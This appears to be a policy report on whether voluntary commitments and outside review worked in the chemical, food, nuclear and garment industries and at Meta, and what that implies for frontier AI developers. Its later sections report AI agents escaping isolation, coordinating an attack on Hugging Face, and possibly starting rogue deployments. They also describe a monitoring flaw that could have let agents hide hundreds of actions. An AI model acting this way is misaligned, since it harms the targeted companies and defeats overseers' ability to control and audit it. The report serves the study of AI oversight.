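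The pledges largely left out the most effective known ways to improve diets. They set no specific goal for sugar, did not restrict marketing, and mentioned prices only for fruit and vegetables. Many of the actions they included gave customers more information, which often does little to change what people eat.

Knai and colleagues wanted to find out whether the Deal changed what companies did, but it applied across England, so they had no obvious comparison group. Instead, they read the plans in which signatories described how they would meet each pledge, and judged whether each action was additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the Deal. Two researchers rated each plan separately, and a third settled disagreements. The table describes their categories, with invented examples of how they might apply to an AI developer.

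| Judgment | What the plan shows | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Probably additional | A new action in response to the pledge | A developer that has never used outside testers promises to start in March |
| Possibly additional | Earlier work that the company promises to extend | A developer that tests its flagship promises to test all its models |
| Not additional | Work already finished or under way | A developer promises to continue tests it has run for years |
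| Impossible to judge | Too little detail, or no plan | A developer promises to "strengthen" its testing |

Signatories' plans listed 312 actions that the researchers could judge. The Deal had probably prompted 82 of them (26%) and possibly prompted another 116 (37%). The remaining 114 (37%) were already complete or under way. Even if the companies had carried out every action, the Deal would have deserved credit for between 82 and 198 of them.

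The results for salt were especially weak. Nearly half the signatories of the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but Knai and colleagues attributed none of those plans to the Deal. A British programme begun in the early 2000s had already combined voluntary agreements to change recipes with a public campaign, and average salt intake had fallen by 16%. Voluntary agreements can therefore accompany real improvements, but the Deal added little to what the earlier programme had achieved.

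These judgments rest on short documents written by the companies. Some signatories may have undersold their plans, although Knai and colleagues thought this unlikely. They took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look better than it was. They could not properly check what companies did afterwards because many progress reports were vague or missing, and newer reports had replaced some older ones on the website. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), a wider analysis, sought to explain the Deal's lack of impact on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work.

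### Testing a new promise for additionality

An observer who counts only completed actions will credit a new promise with work done before it was made. The scores for the 2023 White House pledge had this problem.

The solution is to record what each company was doing just before it signed. The signatories of the 2026 Accord, for example, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A developer that already had a contract with an evaluator in September could meet that deadline by renaming the contract, without changing its practice. If it hired its first evaluator, or gave an existing one access to new systems, the promise would at least have coincided with a change.

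A promise to continue existing work can still be worth having, because it makes quietly abandoning a good practice more embarrassing, and AI developers have abandoned some of theirs. A new action, on the other hand, may not be useful. A food company that prints a new leaflet has done something additional, but its customers may eat exactly as before. The test therefore helps establish what a promise changed, but whether the change did any good has to be measured separately.

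### What the companies chose to cover

| | Responsible Care | Advertising pledges | Responsibility Deal, food pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope | The trade association wrote the codes; each company set its own targets | Trade bodies set minimum terms; most companies defined healthy food | Government and its partners agreed a list; signatories chose from it |
| Main omissions | Required levels of improvement | Teenagers, mixed audiences, packaging | Sugar targets, marketing, most pricing |
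| Comparison | Plants outside the programme | Mostly earlier years | A judgment of what companies would have done anyway |
| Main result | No reduction in pollution, but probably fewer accidents | Far fewer advertisements in children's programmes, with most exposure elsewhere | 26% of listed actions probably additional |

In all three cases, companies committed more readily to activities than to results, and they kept control of the quantity that mattered most. Chemical firms decided how much pollution to cut, and food companies decided how much sugar counted as healthy. The omissions in the food schemes also tended to protect sales, as companies kept access to teenagers, family audiences and supermarket shelves, and the Deal did little about prices.

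The Global Food Research Program (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a summary of research on food industry pledges. It found that the pledges were narrower than most government policies, poorly enforced and inconsistent between companies and countries. It also compared them with earlier self-regulation by tobacco and alcohol companies, and noted that food companies had announced pledges during public debates about new laws. The timing fits the theory that companies offer just enough to prevent a law, though a company that had sincerely changed its mind might also act when public concern was high.

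Evidence from countries with less public pressure supports the theory a little more. Brazil, Thailand and South Africa all had proposals for regulation when companies made pledges there. But by the end of 2009, none of the 24 companies in the South African pledge or the six in the Thai one had published the individual commitments their pledges required. In Australia, all 20 participants in the two pledges with this requirement had done so. Hawkes and Harris suggest that weaker political and public pressure may explain the missing documents.

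### How far the comparison with AI goes

The harms from chemicals and food were frequent enough to measure. Factories reported their pollution every year, and ratings companies counted how many children saw each advertisement. Even with records for 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could estimate the effect on serious accidents only roughly.

Frontier AI offers far less data. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If better commitments halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 61%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the commitments had worked.

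Researchers could count less serious incidents instead, such as agents that escape from test environments. But much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from developers, and a company that looks harder for them and discloses more will seem more dangerous. King and Lenox faced a mild form of this problem. Members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

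A comparison group is also harder to find for frontier AI developers. King and Lenox's data covered about 1,500 chemical firms, most of which were not members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that nearly all firms in concentrated industries usually adopt a programme at the same time, so researchers cannot easily isolate its effect. The few frontier developers fit that description.

The difference between pollution and accidents under Responsible Care may be the most useful guide to what AI developers will do voluntarily. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers, as a chemical firm does after an explosion. A model's help with a pathogen may be as hard to trace as routine pollution. Responsible Care's record therefore suggests that developers will do more on their own about break-ins than about help with pathogens. The emphasis on containment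 and monitoring after the 2026 incidents fits that expectation, but two companies over a few months are too small a sample to test it.

Even the encouraging result for accidents may not carry over to AI. Chemical plants had to obey federal safety law whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and inspectors could fine them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to government regulation. AI developers would have weaker reasons to carry out the reforms they set themselves if no comparable law applied to them.

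## Whether outside review made reform go further in other industries

In the chemical, food and public health schemes, companies chose their own reforms and largely judged their own progress. An outside reviewer might have pushed them to reform further, or might only have approved their paperwork. The evidence on this from other industries is one large randomised trial, a few statistical comparisons and several case studies.

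### Environmental audits in Gujarat

The trial took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules look strict. Audit teams must requalify every two years, an audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

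Audit prices suggested that many audits were incomplete. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge so little only by skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the usual rules and put 233 under new ones, which made four changes:

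- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

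Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, including 73% that were just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

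Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

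The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring either penalty on a plant slightly over the limit.

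Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial cannot show which change accounted for most of the effect, because plants under the new rules received all of them at once. Separating the effects would have required more groups, such as one with random assignment but no repeat visits, and there were too few plants for that.

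When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the earlier trend, which suggests that pay mattered. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat visits helped. Even under the usual rules, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

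Judging by the costs, the changes seem to have depended on one another. Measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual one. With higher pay alone, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. The repeat visits made that risky, because if an auditor invented the readings on ten plant visits, the colleges had about an 89% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). Yet if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won business. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old fee, honest ones could not have afforded the tests.

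The reform also relied on a regulator willing to shut plants down and on pollutants that a second team could measure with the same equipment. The second condition is harder to meet for AI. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, no instrument can show who is right. A second team could still find out whether the first had run the tests it reported, which many auditors in Gujarat had not done.

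The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Certificates for chemical companies

Responsible Care, the chemical industry programme that had failed to reduce pollution in its early years, adopted a weaker form of outside review in 2005, when it began requiring members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years. They found no statistically significant difference between the change in members' accident records after 2005 and the change at other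 companies.

Certification may still have had some effect. Serious accidents are so rare that a study could miss a moderate improvement, and an average can hide progress at some plants. But the results are unsurprising given how certification worked. Members hired their own certifiers, who examined the company's management system, including its procedures, records and staff duties. A company could therefore earn its certificate by keeping good records without reducing its pollution. This is means–ends decoupling, and a more honest certifier would not have prevented it, because the certificate did not depend on emissions.

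### Promises under a regulator's eye

Close government inspection can make voluntary promises more reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities that made this promise were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties.

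These two findings are compatible because threats and inspections give a company different incentives. A company that promises reform under a direct threat may lose interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspections continue after the promise, and because competitors face them too, a careful company is less likely to lose business to a careless one.

AI developers compare badly on both counts, because they have made many of their promises after incidents or while legislators were considering bills, and no government inspector visits them regularly. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They concluded that self-policing could not replace enforcement based on deterrence.

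### Peer review in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant watching how it operates. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others.

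The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear companies accept scrutiny from their peers. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so each company has a reason to press the weakest performers to improve.

Plant owners also have incentives besides peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. These incentives mattered less at first at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's senior managers, and the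 company's top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

INPO keeps its plant reports and grades confidential. This encourages staff to admit mistakes, but people living near a plant cannot find out its grade, and independent researchers cannot test whether poor grades predict accidents. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing includes a report by federal auditors criticizing the NRC's handling of the case. INPO's evaluations received no comparable public examination, so outsiders could not easily tell whether its teams had missed the warning signs or had pointed them out in vain.

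INPO and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still work closely together, and they jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026) for an international safety treaty.

All this evidence comes from individual cases. American nuclear plants became much safer after 1979, but federal regulation, equipment and training changed in the same period. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

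### Two schemes for garment factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked working conditions at factories in the building, but not whether the structure was sound.

Clothing companies responded to the Rana Plaza factory collapse with two inspection schemes. European brands including H&M and Primark worked with trade unions to create the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. North American retailers such as Walmart and Gap created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety without union partners. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) treats the Accord as an example of industrial democracy and the Alliance as an example of corporate social responsibility.

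The Bangladesh Accord was legally binding. According to Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?*, unions could take a brand to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. Most American retailers refused to sign because of its legal force and open-ended cost.

The company-led Alliance was in some respects more ambitious than the Accord. The Regulatory Review's *Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?* (2013) notes that the Alliance promised to inspect all its members' factories within a year, whereas the Accord set lighter requirements for minor suppliers. Under both schemes, brands had to stop buying from factories that persistently failed. Only the Accord gave unions a legal remedy against a brand that broke its own promises.

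Both schemes inspected factories and oversaw repairs. NYU Stern (2017), a report from New York University's business school, concluded that such foreign initiatives had improved conditions in many factories, and counted 2,334 initial inspections across the two schemes. But together the schemes covered only about 63% of the 5.1 million workers in export factories, leaving out roughly 1.9 million.

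It is hard to tell how much the Accord's legal force added, because the two schemes worked in the same country at the same time and some factories supplied members of both. Critics cited in EHS Today's *One year later Rana Plaza responses highlight differences* objected that the Alliance did not publish its audit results or let employees refuse unsafe work. But legal force did not guarantee that the Accord's brands would keep every promise. They had committed to ensure that factories had enough money for repairs, yet none of the managers interviewed by researchers writing for the London School of Economics reported receiving a loan or other help.

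The similarities between the two schemes may matter more than the differences. Unlike the earlier auditors, inspectors for both schemes looked for the specific defects that kill people, and a factory that refused to fix them could lose its customers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board was a model for some proposals for independent oversight of AI developers, but its main power is narrow. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it reviews whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta must carry out its decision. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

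Users reported a sexualised AI-generated video that impersonated a woman on Instagram, but Meta left it up. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that the Board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended that it let people name trusted friends who could report such material for them. Meta had to obey the order, which affected one video, but could refuse the recommendation, which might have helped many other people.

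#### How many recommendations Meta has followed

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). This is the newest total, but it doesn't show how many recommendations Meta carried out. On implementation, the Board's report on 2024 gives only a combined figure, with Meta having carried out or made progress on 74% of the more than 300 recommendations made since January 2021 (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board requires proof from Meta before it accepts that a recommendation has been implemented.

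The 74% includes recommendations on which Meta had only made progress, so it does not show how many changes Meta had finished. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos wrote that Meta had adopted about 75% "either whole or in part", which is too generous if their figure also includes recommendations on which Meta had only made progress.

An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 lists the status of 89 recommendations:

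| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

Some recommendations have changed Meta's practice. Meta now tells more users when it has removed their posts because a government reported them as illegal. Turner reports that over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

#### What the Board cannot decide

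Meta's Oversight Board cannot make binding decisions on how the company ranks posts, designs its apps for teenagers, sells advertising or releases AI models. Even the Board's coverage of moderation has grown slowly. It began work in 2020 (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*) but did not rule on permanently disabled accounts until June 2026 (MLex, *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says*, 2026).

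Meta can also change the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 it ended outside fact-checking in the United States and dropped some restrictions on insulting gay people and women. The Board replied in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), but could not block the new rules.

Later that year, Meta asked for advice on extending Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts, to other countries. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, explains that the Board listed conditions, such as armed conflict, under which Meta should exclude a country or delay the launch there. The Board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion, and this advice was not binding either.

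Meta pays for the Board through a trust. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024 and has since added an undisclosed sum. Funding the Board several years ahead makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling, but the Board will eventually need Meta to renew the money.

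### Five features of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who selects and pays it, who sets the scope of its review, who can publish its findings, and what happens if those findings are unfavorable.

| Scheme | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual rules | The plant | The plant | The state | Auditor reports to the regulator | Possible fine or closure, if the regulator believes the report |
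| Gujarat, new rules | Random draw | Central fund | The state | Auditor reports to the regulator | The same penalties, based on more reliable reports |
| INPO | INPO | All operators, through fees | INPO | Findings stay confidential | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC |
| Certified Responsible Care | The company | The company | The trade association | Mainly the company | The company must correct faults to keep its certificate |
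| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions | Brands | Brands and unions | The scheme | Factories can lose orders; unions can take brands to arbitration |
| Company-led Alliance | Brands | Brands | Brands | The scheme | Factories can lose orders |
| Oversight Board | The Board, after Meta chose its first leaders | Meta, through a trust | Mainly Meta | The Board | Meta must act on the post but may reject wider changes |

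Industry funding alone does not seem to make outside review fail. Nuclear operators pay for INPO, and clothing brands paid for the Bangladesh inspections. The greater danger is letting companies switch to a more lenient reviewer. Nuclear operators have no rival institute to choose, and Bangladeshi factories could not pick their own inspectors.

Publication also matters less when the findings go to someone with the power to act on them. In Gujarat, pollution fell even though the auditors reported to the regulator and not to the public. Where no one has that power, publication may be the only way for a bad finding to have consequences, and the Oversight Board's experience suggests that even published criticism does not always force a company to change.

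Even independent reviewers examine only what their assignment covers. Honest auditors at Rana Plaza could have reported accurately on working hours and still missed the danger from the building. How reviewers are chosen and paid affects whether they report truthfully, but they will examine new issues only if their assignment is broadened.

These inferences are less secure than the trial's result, because the schemes differ in many other ways. Still, the White House Accord of 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system in the features that the trial changed. The developer apparently chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests. Unlike Gujarat, the Accord also has no list of things to measure and no regulator with the power to punish.

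The signatories could fix some of this without a law. They could agree on a list of required tests, pay into a common fund, draw lots to match auditors with developers, and have a second team repeat one test in five. With so few qualified evaluators, a random draw might often produce a conflict of interest, so they would need to exclude some pairings. But they would struggle to create a penalty that members could not escape by leaving.

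## What outside reviewers have been allowed to do at AI developers

An auditor in Gujarat could visit a plant, take samples and report the results to a regulator. Frontier AI developers let their first outside testers do much less. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, look for dangerous abilities in early versions of the model. The team ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023 the team became a separate non-profit, METR, which later had to correct the impression that it was an auditor.

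METR said these evaluations were informal pilots or research collaborations and provided no meaningful oversight. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model that a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

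Over the next three years, developers gave reviewers better access and more freedom to publish. But developers still chose the reviewers and agreed in advance on what each would examine.

### Testing on the developer's terms

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which are credit for running their models. Many other evaluators charge. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results.

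In the same post, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers. Under these contracts, the output of unreleased models and the testers' own work are OpenAI's confidential information. Testers may use their work for research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish any of it. OpenAI says it checks proposed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A tester who found that an unreleased model deceived its supervisors would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn anyone outside the company.

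Outside advice sometimes changed what OpenAI did. In 2025 the company ran an experiment on a narrow question: how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone fine-tuned it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response. So that readers could see what the review had achieved, it also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

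A reviewer's refusal to give an opinion had less effect. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, and its *Scheming research* lists those it has examined for OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. No commitment required Anthropic to wait, and it released the model that month.

### Reviewing the developer's reasoning

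In October 2025, METR began to review Anthropic's arguments as well as its models. The first of these reviews covered a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

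In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models already scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

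A survey of 16 staff is a small basis for a conclusion about catastrophic risk. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said the model could not do the job, up to 17% of its staff might have disagreed (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). METR could compare the survey with its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete. When METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's next Risk Report that autumn, it had much more internal data.

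Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a single METR exercise to assess whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

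The four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had received in earlier work. The companies could leave without disclosure. This made it easier for a hesitant company to take part, but it would also have let a company with embarrassing results withdraw unnoticed. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

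OpenAI invited two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This review was the first major test of whether outsiders could investigate an incident, since earlier reviews had dealt mainly with what might happen.

Reuters reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

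The report of 26 August revealed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To read all of these on site in six days, three researchers would each have had to read almost 3,900 items a day, or one every seven or eight seconds.

The three reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers also acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. The main findings may still be right, but the team could easily have missed something, and more reviewers would have helped as much as better access.

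OpenAI also influenced the text. It redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. METR and Redwood told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about what to write and redact. A developer can therefore soften a report without a right to veto it, because it can decline to invite reviewers next time.

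The report's effect on OpenAI is hard to tell because the company had announced its largest set of reforms on 18 August, eight days before publication. The researchers' questions during their visits may have influenced those reforms, but so may OpenAI's own investigation.

### Three weeks with the monitoring system

A second project at OpenAI produced a clearer result. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that spring.

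CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. A full account would help someone defeat the system, but that is no reason to hide that a redaction exists. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in the future.

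The findings went to the people who could fix the faults, but unlike Gujarat's regulator, those people worked for the organisation under review.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

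Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI disputes all this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter covered, and denies that raising safety concerns played any part in the decision to fire them. In the letter, the three had asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and OpenAI said it agreed with both requests.

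Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not specified what the three disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who helps reviewers every day might well break a rule about confidential material. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to tell reviewers less, and the three said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. A written list of what employees may share with an approved reviewer would protect both the staff and OpenAI's secrets.

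### The argument over publication

Meanwhile, reviewers and developers were negotiating a new arrangement in which embedded assessors would work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems or staff. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Amodei said assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

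The companies were worried about trade secrets. An assessor who learns an efficient training method at one company could take it to another, but a description of that method may also be the best evidence of how dangerous the resulting model is. The companies discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would probably make staff less candid in interviews. A ban on working for two companies at once would shrink an already small pool of assessors, though it might be tolerable if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations.

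Evaluators can also be targets of attacks. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic told Reuters that the reported demands did not fairly describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

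More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Explaining why such terms matter, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for access, whether or not anyone tells them so.

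### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

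The exclusion of privileged material could keep important evidence from reviewers. If a company's lawyers lead its inquiry into an incident, they may claim privilege over the documents that would best explain who made which decision.

METR is in the highest of three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
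- Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Hugging Face and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, were also in discussions or the early stages of work with Anthropic.

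A tiered system is sensible when a company has never worked with a reviewer. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier has a reason to be agreeable in its first report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the conditions for promotion, such as meeting a security standard, and letting someone else judge whether an evaluator has met them.

### How redaction worked in practice

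The most important outside finding of the autumn came from METR's review, published on 5 November, of the automation part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the review began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The review still shows what a reviewer with unusually good access can learn, and what a developer may prevent it from publishing.

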